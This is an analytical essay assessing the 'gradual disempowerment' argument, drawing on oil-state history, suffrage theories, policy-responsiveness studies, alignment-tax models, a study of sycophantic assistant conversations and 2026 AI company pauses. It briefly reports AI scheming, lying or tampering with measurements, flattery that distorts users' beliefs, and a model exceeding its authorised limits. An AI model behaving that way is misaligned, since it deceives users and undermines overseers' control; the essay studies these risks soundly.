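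Alaska went further and abolished its personal income tax in 1980, when oil money was pouring in. It had become a state in 1959, nine years before the discovery of its largest oilfield. In 1976 voters approved a permanent fund for part of the oil income, and since 1982 the fund has provided a yearly dividend to nearly every resident. When officials asked in 1999 whether they could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, about 83% of voters said no.

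But after oil prices fell, Alaska's governor cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that politicians could set the amount annually. Alaskans kept their elections and still receive dividends, but the amount is not guaranteed. If the dividend had been their only income, they would have lost about half of it that year.

Autocracies with similar resource wealth also treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014 and a ruler who had been in power since the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained extremely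 poor. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to list Oman among oil states whose citizens mostly live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they fear for their power. Oman's sultan, for example, fought an armed rebellion in the south in his first years on the throne. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but take little comfort from it, because a ruler who has bought off a revolt can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make the next revolt hopeless. If Drago and Laine are right, people would lose the leverage that Zvi considers most important.

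The fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 shows how much an oil-rich ruler still depended on people. Striking oil workers cut off much of his government's income, and the army declared itself neutral. If machines had pumped the oil and guarded the palace, neither could have happened. Proponents can fairly argue that the history of oil states makes the danger look smaller than it is, because every oil state has still needed workers and soldiers.

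### Why elites shared the vote

States have existed for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred of them. If people won the vote because elites needed or feared them, they might lose it when elites no longer do, though it may be safer if they won it for other reasons.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Suppose workers threaten to revolt during a hard winter. The rich can promise them poor relief, but the workers know the rich can break that promise once the danger passes in summer, so it doesn't satisfy them. Giving them the vote works better because they can use it to defend poor relief even when they are no longer threatening to revolt.

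Britain's Reform Act of 1832 provides some evidence for this account. Between the elections of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers smashed threshing machines and burned barns in the Swing Riots. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that reformers did better in English constituencies with more riots nearby. But the Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and the labourers who had rioted got almost nothing.

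Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offer a rival explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). When few people can vote, a politician can win by giving jobs and favours to a small group of supporters. With a large electorate there aren't enough favours to go round, so politicians have to offer things that benefit everyone, such as clean water and sewers. Most existing voters may prefer that, because they aren't getting the favours. They can therefore vote to share power even if nobody threatens them. Lizzeri and Persico point to the growth of public health spending in British towns in the nineteenth century.

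On this rival account, democracy could survive the end of human work if enough of the powerful still preferred fair public services to a system of favours. But their reason for preferring them may weaken. Rich townspeople wanted sewers partly because cholera spread from poor districts to theirs, and owners who lived among robots would have less contact with everyone else.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives skeptics some support, because it holds that the vote keeps working after the threat of revolt has gone. But elites might take the vote back. Factory owners could tolerate democracy partly because their taxes helped educate the workers they needed, and because a crackdown could stop production. In an economy without human work, public spending would bring owners little in return, and repression would do less damage to production. Voters who lived entirely on government payments might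 also demand a larger share of the owners' income. Elites would then have a stronger motive to end democracy and fewer reasons not to.

### Pensioners and the power of votes

Pensioners are the skeptics' best counterexample. Most of them do no paid work and will never fight in a war, yet politicians are afraid to upset them. In the 2024 American presidential election, according to the Census Bureau, about 75% of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with about 48% of those aged 18 to 24. Since 2011 Britain has had a "triple lock", which usually raises the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%.

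A recent policy reversal in Britain shows how this power works. In July 2024 a new government announced it would end winter fuel payments for about ten million pensioners. Pensioners couldn't go on strike, and nobody expected them to revolt. But the policy was very unpopular, the governing party did badly in local elections in May 2025, and the next month ministers restored the payment to about nine million people.

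Proponents can reply that pensioners are protected because they live among workers and soldiers whom the state still needs. Those workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. A government that abolished elections to save money on pensions would also take the vote from the people who run the power stations and the army. If nobody worked, this protection would disappear, because the state would no longer need anyone.

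The reply explains why elections survive today better than it explains why pensioners do so well in them. Once elections are secure, people without economic leverage can clearly use them to get what they want. Pensioners' success is therefore evidence against any version of the premise in which votes become useless as soon as people stop working, but it doesn't show that a government with AI soldiers would keep holding elections it might lose.

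### How far governments respond now

Knowing how responsive governments are now helps in judging whether they would become less so. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions from American opinion surveys between 1981 and 2002. For each proposed change, they recorded the views of middle-income people, high-income people and the main interest groups, and whether the change happened within about four years.

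A policy change happened about 18% of the time when only a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did. The opinions of people with average incomes made almost no difference once Gilens and Page had controlled for the other groups. Many readers concluded that ordinary Americans already had no influence.

Later researchers questioned that conclusion, because the rich and the middle class usually want the same thing. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalyzed the data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way about 53% of the time and the middle class about 47%. The rich may still have more influence if they win on the questions that matter most to them, but these results are very different from what we would expect if the government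 ignored everyone else.

When rich and ordinary people agree, it is hard to tell whom the government is obeying. Peter Enns, another of the critics, notes in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that ordinary people can be well represented even if politicians follow only the rich. In 2002, whom politicians followed hardly mattered to people on most questions. It would matter much more if AI made owners rich and left everyone else without wages, because the two groups would then have less in common. These studies can't settle what would happen then, because their data include no such case.

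### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most direct attack on the idea that governments would drift away from their citizens without serious opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contain only reinforcing feedback. In both, the people who lose out never organise well enough to reverse the process. He thinks this treats technology as what drives history and people as onlookers.

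Jedlička expects conflict instead. Those who depend on AI for their income might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and those who have lost work or freedom might define themselves against it. People who feel their freedom is restricted often try to regain it, a response psychologists call reactance. He also notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than nineteenth-century weavers did. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

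He uses "social singularity" to mean the point when people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to change its course. Similarly, in a bank run, a rumour that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and cause the failure. If enough people believe that AI will make them powerless, they might act on that belief years before it could come true.

The complaint about feedback is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues describe in detail how a loss of influence in one part of society can cause losses elsewhere, and they say much less about resistance. But they do address revolt, arguing that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early, so it would have less reason to give way. To refute them, Jedlička has to show that people could still win, which his historical cases can't do. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in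 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots. The state used human soldiers to put down both, at a time when it needed the rioters' work. Jedlička also accepts that suppressing an uprising can strengthen those in power, perhaps permanently.

His argument is stronger on timing. People can see AI coming, and if they resist while governments still depend on them, they will have the same leverage that past movements had. Proponents therefore need to explain why people would wait until they were powerless, or why an earlier victory wouldn't last. This is harder to explain for a gradual change than for a sudden takeover, unless the early stages are pleasant enough that few people want to resist.

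He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection, China's ruling party keeps tight control of its economy, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five large blocs has a 50% chance of leaving its people powerless. The chance that all five do so is about 3% if their outcomes are independent, but 50% if they all share the same outcome. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect the higher figure, since a country that gave up growth to protect its people could lose power to countries that didn't. The strength of this pressure depends largely on how much growth a country would have to give up.

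Jedlička gives no probabilities, and conflict could end well or badly. A frightened government might respond to an anti-AI movement by automating its police sooner. His critique is a good reason to be less confident in any single forecast, including the skeptics' forecast that society will adjust. It weakens the prediction of a smooth, worldwide and permanent loss of influence more than the prediction that some countries will end up under a small elite.

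### What the politics of 2026 can show

American politicians have started to respond to voters' worries about AI, although unevenly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that his administration considered too burdensome, but states have kept legislating on AI.

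Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and required them to tell people when they use it in decisions such as hiring and firing. The state had already banned AI from providing therapy without a licensed professional, which directly protects therapists' jobs. California's governor, by contrast, vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI to dismiss people. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it deals with disasters and does little to protect wages.

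Counting AI laws would also overstate how much control people have gained, because a law may have little effect once passed. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. They couldn't tell how many employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

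The federal government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. No court can enforce it. An official might sign it to reassure voters without upsetting the industry, or in the hope of passing a law later, so the accord provides almost no evidence of which aim the government has.

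The congressional elections of November 2026 are a better test, because voters and some AI companies want different things. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress. AI companies are not all on one side, though, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Researchers could compare how candidates did when they took a popular position on AI despite heavy spending against them, and then check whether the winners voted as they had promised. The number of seats each party wins is weak evidence, because most people vote on other issues.

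Even a clear victory for voters today would be weak evidence that governments will still listen once they no longer need people. In 2026 governments still rely on people for taxes, work and soldiers, so both sides expect them to respond to voters to some extent. Suppose, for illustration, that a government that will always listen has an 80% chance of passing strong AI laws now, and one that will eventually stop listening has a 70% chance. Passing those laws would then give a likelihood ratio of about 1.14, which would raise someone's confidence in the skeptics' view from 50% to only 53%.

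A failure to respond would be somewhat more informative. On the same numbers, the chance of no strong laws is 20% in the first country and 30% in the second. That ratio of 1.5 would move the same person to 60% confidence in the proponents' view. If a government ignored a large and lasting majority while it still needed those people, there would be little reason to expect it to treat them better later.

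Laws passed now may affect the outcome even if they do little to help predict it. Norway's institutions were already in place when the oil money came, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the vote was a way to make a temporary advantage last. A law that requires human judges or limits automated policing would be far easier to pass while judges and police officers are still people who can object.

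## Judging whether people would see the loss coming and stop it

A law that protects people's influence helps only if somebody sees the need for it in time. Davidson expects truthful AI advisers to warn the few leaders who matter while they can still make a deal. Greenblatt also expects people to ask AI where events are heading.

### Warnings and bargains

Greenblatt's version of the argument relies mostly on selfishness. Shareholders, directors and ministers want to keep their power, so before changing how their organisation works they would ask an AI adviser whether the change would sideline them. He accepts that many other people might be deluded about what was happening, but doesn't believe the most powerful people would never ask.

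Proponents doubt that good advice would be enough. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one asked why political leaders today so often appoint bad advisers or listen to them. Another proponent, debating Greenblatt, imagined an AI that truthfully warns someone that their country is heading for disempowerment and needs drastic reform, but then declines to help because its rules forbid it to destabilise the government.

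A leader might also believe the warning and carry on anyway. One of the paper's co-authors suggested that some people would accept a deal in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI does whatever it wants. Each person who takes such a deal gains an advantage now, which puts pressure on everyone else to do the same.

Davidson thinks leaders could escape this pressure because they would face each other again and again. Suppose two leaders choose each year between restraint and racing. If both show restraint, each gains 3 points, and if both race, each gains 1. If only one races, that leader gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, racing always pays better. But if one leader races and the other then races every year in response, the first leader gains 5 once and 1 a year afterwards. With δ as the chance that there will be another year, restraint pays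 if

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 0.5. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that Davidson's argument depends on the contest continuing after a year of racing. If one year of racing could win the contest for good, the winner would have no reason to fear later retaliation. Davidson's reasoning therefore applies better to a slow economic rivalry than to a sprint to build the first overwhelmingly powerful AI.

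Each leader must also be able to tell what the other is doing. Davidson described how this could fail when he tried to argue the proponents' case. One country's AI could trust another's only after inspecting its code and training data. The second country would refuse the inspection because the first country's AI might pass on secrets. The co-author added that even leaders who want a deal may disagree about how to divide the gains.

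Davidson expects power to be concentrated among fewer people by then, which would make a deal easier. That is a reason to doubt that all humans would lose influence, but it gives people excluded from the deal little assurance that they would keep theirs.

### A tax paid once or again and again

If the leaders fail to agree and only some companies are careful, the outcome depends on the alignment tax, the extra burden of making AI systems aligned. Greenblatt thinks most of this is a one-time burden for a company, whereas he understood the proponent he was debating to expect it to continue forever. He called this difference a crux.

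He explained his view with two imaginary AI companies. The careless company is happy for power to pass to its AI systems and their successors. The careful company wants its own people to control as much as possible. No government intervenes. The careful company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead.

If alignment is already solved, caution puts a company at almost no disadvantage. The careful company's AI can do whatever its rival's AI does while leaving people to decide how to use the proceeds, so the careful company wins about half the time.

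If alignment isn't solved, the careful company spends an extra month on it, and Greenblatt supposes that this works half the time. The company stays in front only if it started more than a month ahead. Leads between +1 and +3 months cover two of the six months in the range, so this happens in a third of cases. Its chance of winning with aligned AI is

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

The month of work has cut the chance of this loss from 50% to about 17%. Greenblatt regards it as a single loss because AI that is aligned well enough can help align its successors.

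Now suppose every new generation of AI needs another month of work. After n generations, the careful company's chance is

(3 − n) / 6 × 1/2

even if only the first month's work can fail. The table compares the two cases, using Greenblatt's illustrative numbers.

| Generations of AI | Careful company's chance if it pays once | Its chance if it pays a month each time |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | about 17% | about 17% |
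| **2** | about 17% | about 8% |
| **3** | about 17% | 0% |

By the third generation, the careful company has used up even the largest lead it could have started with. Better alignment research would not prevent this unless it also became faster.

Greenblatt questioned whether the winner would take everything. If both companies survive, the outcome depends on their shares of resources. Suppose they start equal and the careful one gives up 10% of its resources once. Its share falls from 50% to about 47% and stays there. If it instead falls 10% further behind its competitor every year, its share is about 26% after ten years and 0.5% after fifty.

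The proponent's best reason to expect safety to be a recurring expense is that each new model needs new checks, however well the last one behaved. Even if an AI is perfectly aligned, its developer can't responsibly rely on it without strong evidence that it is. The proponent expects this evidence to remain very expensive, and so expects companies that skip the checks to release their products first.

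A recurring cost doesn't always ruin the companies that pay it. Airlines inspect their aircraft year after year without losing out to careless rivals, because every airline has to do it. AI could also make the checks cheaper. A careful company is in serious trouble only if the cost of checking is recurring, large and avoidable by its rivals.

Greenblatt also denies that losing this race would count as gradual disempowerment. In his example, the careful company fails to align its AI and the careless one never tries to keep control, so he would call the result a failure of alignment. A proponent who wins the argument about the tax would still have to show that people could lose control even if they want to keep it and have AI that obeys them.

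### Whether half-aligned AI would last

Davidson's reason for doubting that slightly misaligned, flattering AI would last is also a reason to expect the tax to shrink. He imagines millions of AI researchers that think more than a hundred times as fast as people and work on alignment for years, so any early progress they made would speed up the rest.

He also found some weaknesses in this argument. Alignment might get harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complicated, so that even millions of researchers would not catch up. Or companies might know how to build truthful AI but choose not to sell it because its answers make them look bad, in which case more research would not help.

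Davidson replies that AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that this honesty may carry over to other subjects. Employees would also want truthful AI for themselves. But claims about long-term harm are among the hardest to check. If an AI says that handing over one more decision will cause no harm thirty years from now, nobody can test that in time to correct the AI.

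### Whom a government's AI would serve

Even if the technical problem were solved, Kulveit expects that a government's AI that served the state as a whole would leave officials merely approving its decisions. If it instead served particular people, such as the American president, the country would be moving from a republic toward a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

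Davidson replies that officials could change the AI's goals, and that an AI serving the state should in any case pursue the state's formal aims, which include protecting its people. Greenblatt thinks leaders are too shrewd to put an organisation under an AI that follows a mission statement instead of their orders. Kulveit, by contrast, thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than they control it, and so may not be free to change the AI's goals.

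Besides the two options Kulveit describes, a parliament, a court and a ministry could each have its own AI, just as each has its own staff now. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. These arrangements would preserve some of the rivalry that keeps officials in check today, although people might find it hard to follow what their representatives were arguing about.

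### Who shapes what people want

The argument so far is based on people's wishes being fixed. If AI can change what people want, they might welcome losing influence.

Davidson accepts that AI may produce most of the books, films and news, but argues that people will still decide what sells if they have most of the money. He expects those who let AI exploit them to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy those who flourish. An ideology that favoured human extinction would also have to overcome people's strong instinct to stay alive.

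Kulveit thinks this treats culture too much like an ordinary market. Economists usually take people's preferences as given and ask how companies meet them, but preferences come largely from culture. His example is the social network X, where people with almost no money in India and Pakistan run anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in the United States. He says they affect even Elon Musk's views, though Musk is more than ten million times richer.

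Davidson answered that the AIs producing culture would have human owners, who could decide what the AIs make. He added that ideas that harmed Musk would tend to reduce his power, so they would not spread far among successful people. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money. The owners of a future clickbait company might be thousands of shareholders who never look at what it makes, and the company would lose out to rivals if it held back.

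They also disagree about how fast culture can change. Davidson notes that big cultural changes often happen because older people die, so culture would change more slowly if people lived much longer. The reply was that older people usually lose their influence well before they die, once they stop working and fall out of touch. Proponents fear that almost everyone will lose influence in the same way.

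An experiment from June gives Kulveit some support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. They moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved attitudes by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). AI was also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

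The experiment used text, so the canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces, which probably matter a lot in their normal work. It also measured what one persuader could do in one conversation, whereas in an election or a public debate both sides would have AI, and their efforts might partly cancel out. Whoever controls a persuasive AI chooses what it argues for, so the result by itself suggests a danger that a few people will gain power at least as much as a danger that everyone will lose influence.

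### What people do when AI advises them

Davidson's hope that people will turn away from harmful AI is easier to test, because hundreds of millions of people already use AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The other two researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

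They looked for conversations that could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. A user might ask whether a partner is abusive and accept Claude's answer without thinking it over, or send a breakup message exactly as Claude wrote it. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the ratings mostly describe the potential for harm. The researchers separately looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user returning to say they regretted a message.

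| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| **Severe potential to distort beliefs** | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| **Severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis** | about 1 in 300 |
| **Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs** | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| **Signs that a user had acted against their values** | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would mean about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. In the problem cases, Claude most often agreed too eagerly with what the user already believed, and rarely invented falsehoods. This eager agreement is close to the flattery in Davidson's half-aligned scenario.

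Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole increase. But people who rate conversations are an unusual group, and its makeup may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell towards the end of the period.

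Users gave above-average approval to the potentially harmful conversations and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when they had acted against their values, often by sending a message they regretted. Davidson's corrective therefore seems to work when harm is quick and obvious. It works poorly when people don't know they have been misled, which would probably be the case with a slow loss of influence.

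The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like and helps developers train an assistant. On 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers, the model didn't strongly favour such answers, but it did little to screen them out, so ordinary training may leave this kind of flattery in place. However, people inside an AI company looked for the problem and published what they found, as Davidson would expect.

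The study covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation alone, so it misses most of what users did afterwards. The AI ratings came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. The study also measures something different from gradual disempowerment, because a person could see the world accurately, live by their values and still have no say over the economy or the state.

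Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two might be connected through competition between people who work with AI and people who don't, which would begin before AI competes with people directly. If the people who work with AI win, and AI has pulled their work away from what they value, more and more of society's important work will drift in the same direction. Nobody has yet shown this happening.

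### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies give the best recent evidence of how people respond to a danger they can see while rivals are close to catching up. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this promise in February and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Proponents would predict this, since a company known for its caution weakened its main commitment as competition grew. Skeptics can answer that a company may sensibly refuse to stop alone and still be willing to stop if others do too.

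In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to control it. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the American government to support work on such tools. Davidson is right that insiders would notice a danger, at least one of this kind, but these insiders said they couldn't yet stop it.

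OpenAI did stop some of its work. After a serious security incident involving its AI agents, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been forced to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. It paused more work in September after another incident. It then shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

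These decisions slowed OpenAI down and probably cost it money, and no law required them. They count against the view that competition leaves companies no choice. But they all followed failures that engineers could see, and few customers want AI agents that ignore their instructions. Gradual disempowerment might never produce such a failure, because each system could do exactly what its buyer wanted. OpenAI's pauses are therefore good evidence that companies react to accidents, but much weaker evidence that they would react to a slow loss of influence.

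Anthropic also paused some training over the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). This is the best evidence so far for Davidson's claim that a few leaders can reach an understanding quickly. However, the companies had not agreed on a schedule, a method of inspection or a penalty for cheating.

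According to a Fudan University account of a proposed pause, a real agreement would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time, under the same conditions and with effective verification. Competition law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. By November, lawyers were advising AI companies on this problem, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

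On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

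As a rough guide, a company in Greenblatt's example that gives up six weeks stays ahead only if its lead was longer than that, which happens in a quarter of cases. Two such delays would use up the largest possible lead. Anthropic's actual setback was smaller, because it continued its smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than a hundred other employees were due to follow.

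This episode helps skeptics more than OpenAI's pauses do, because Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong. But outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. The blogger still believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic still released two new models in November.

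Outside inspectors could make such promises easier to check. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are letting evaluators in but withholding some of the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. In Davidson's hypothetical scenario, countries fail to reach a deal for much the same reason.

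Anthropic will also now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. If its rivals don't wait too, Anthropic would lose about three months to them over six such models, which equals the largest lead in Greenblatt's example. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading American company wait 60 to 90 days, so that none of them would fall behind another by being careful.

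Such a law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Davidson's small group of leaders therefore has to include people in Beijing. The companies' promises to one another have not yet been tested by competition from a rival that made no such promises.

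## How much each premise adds to the overall risk

Someone who has reached a view on work, ownership, governments and people's ability to change course still has to combine those four views into one estimate of the overall risk. Several people have published probabilities, but they were answering different questions.

### What the published numbers measure

Duvenaud gives the highest estimate, a 70–80% probability of "doom" by 2100, according to the summary of his interview with Wiblin. Doom here means that much of what humanity values is destroyed, and the estimate covers every kind of AI disaster. Duvenaud told Wiblin he thinks the most likely future is that gradual disempowerment gets some way along and then people fail to align a powerful AI, or a much faster takeover happens. A skeptic could agree with all of this and still consider it a forecast about misaligned AI.

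In the discussion under the announcement of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter replying to Roger gave a single probability of roughly 40%, with no date, for gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy taken together, so we can't tell how likely the commenter thought it was that all humans would lose influence. The commenter also gave about a 10% probability that, even after developers take precautions, there would be a direct takeover by scheming AI, which pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own goals.

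Roger's own numbers cover only the failure of his condition about honest AI. He put the chance of scheming in AIs that can replace humans at perhaps 20%. Even without scheming, he saw perhaps a 10% chance that AIs would lie egregiously or tamper with measurements despite some effort to stop them. The commenter added the two and got 30%. If the 10% applies only when there is no scheming, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. Neither total is a probability of disempowerment, because several other things would have to go wrong first.

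In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that all humans could lose influence even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He doesn't say how likely those are, but his ratio still limits the probability of this loss of influence, because the three outcomes exclude one another and their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The limit is 1/11, or about 9%, if he means ten times less likely than the other two combined, and 1/21, or about 5%, if he means ten times less likely than each of them.

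In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed far more people, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance among those asked whether future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other respondents were asked only about cases where humans had failed to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower question should have received the lower answer, so the wording alone can apparently double the result. Neither version separates a gradual loss of influence from a sudden one.

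These five numbers don't all refer to the same event, so averaging them would be a mistake. Several of them are compatible. For example, someone could hold the following beliefs about 2100.

| Outcome | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| **Misaligned AI causes a catastrophe** | 35% |
| **A small group of humans holds power permanently** | 35% |
| **All humans lose influence although AI is aligned** | 3.5% |
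| **None of these** | 26.5% |

If this person counts the first three outcomes as doom, their total is 73.5%, within Duvenaud's range. They give a 38.5% chance to power concentration or to everyone losing influence, close to the commenter's 40%, and their estimates match Davidson's ratio exactly. But they disagree with the typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey, whose 5% estimate is far below the chance they give to extinction or the disempowerment of the whole species.

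### Four conditional probabilities

Suppose a proponent and a skeptic agree to forecast the strongest claim, that by 2100 no human will be able to redirect the AI systems that run the economy and the state, or realistically regain that power. They can break the slow route to this outcome into four questions, each of which assumes that the answer to all the earlier ones was "yes". Multiplying the four probabilities then gives the chance of the whole sequence:

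P(W) × P(O | W) × P(G | W, O) × P(C | W, O, G)

The vertical bar means "given". W stands for work losing its value, O for owners losing control, G for governments no longer answering to people, and C for a failure to correct course. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Question | Skeptic | Proponent | Proponent's number divided by skeptic's | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Work:** will human work lose nearly all its value? | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 14% |
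| **Ownership:** if so, will human owners lose control of what their AI-run companies do? | 20% | 60% | 3 | 26% |
| **Government:** if so, will governments stop answering to people, including the officials nominally in charge? | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 30% |
| **Correction:** if so, will people fail to regain control in time? | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 30% |
| **All four** | 0.4% | 26% | 66 | 100% |

The proponent and the skeptic differ by at most 50 percentage points on any question, but the proponent's final estimate is 66 times the skeptic's. The ratios between their answers multiply to 66, so the last column uses logarithms, which add up, to calculate each question's share of the difference. Work's share, for example, is log 1.8 divided by log 66, or 14%.

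The wording of the government question affects the estimate because this outcome requires a state to stop obeying even the people who run it, which is the part Davidson doubts. If the two people were instead estimating the chance that *most* people lose influence, the skeptic would have to raise several inputs. Inputs of 50%, 50%, 40% and 40%, for instance, would give 4%, ten times the earlier result.

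These estimates also assume that no sudden catastrophe comes first. In Zvi's terms, humanity has to get through Phase 1 (alignment and misuse) before it can lose control slowly in Phase 2. Someone who accepts the proponent's 26% for Phase 2 but gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving Phase 1 should put the overall chance of gradual disempowerment at 13%. Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving Phase 1 can't put the overall chance above 10%, even if they are certain about Phase 2. Someone very pessimistic about AI can therefore have a low estimate for gradual disempowerment because they expect a sudden catastrophe first.

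### How much the pace of automation matters

In this example, the dispute about work explains the least of the gap between the two estimates. If the skeptic became certain that human work would lose its value, their estimate would only double, to 0.8%. If the proponent came down to the skeptic's 50% on this premise, their estimate would fall to about 15%, which is still alarming. Agreeing about time horizons and labour shares would therefore leave the two far apart on the overall risk. Researchers have much better data on work than on the other three questions, which may be one reason people argue about it so often.

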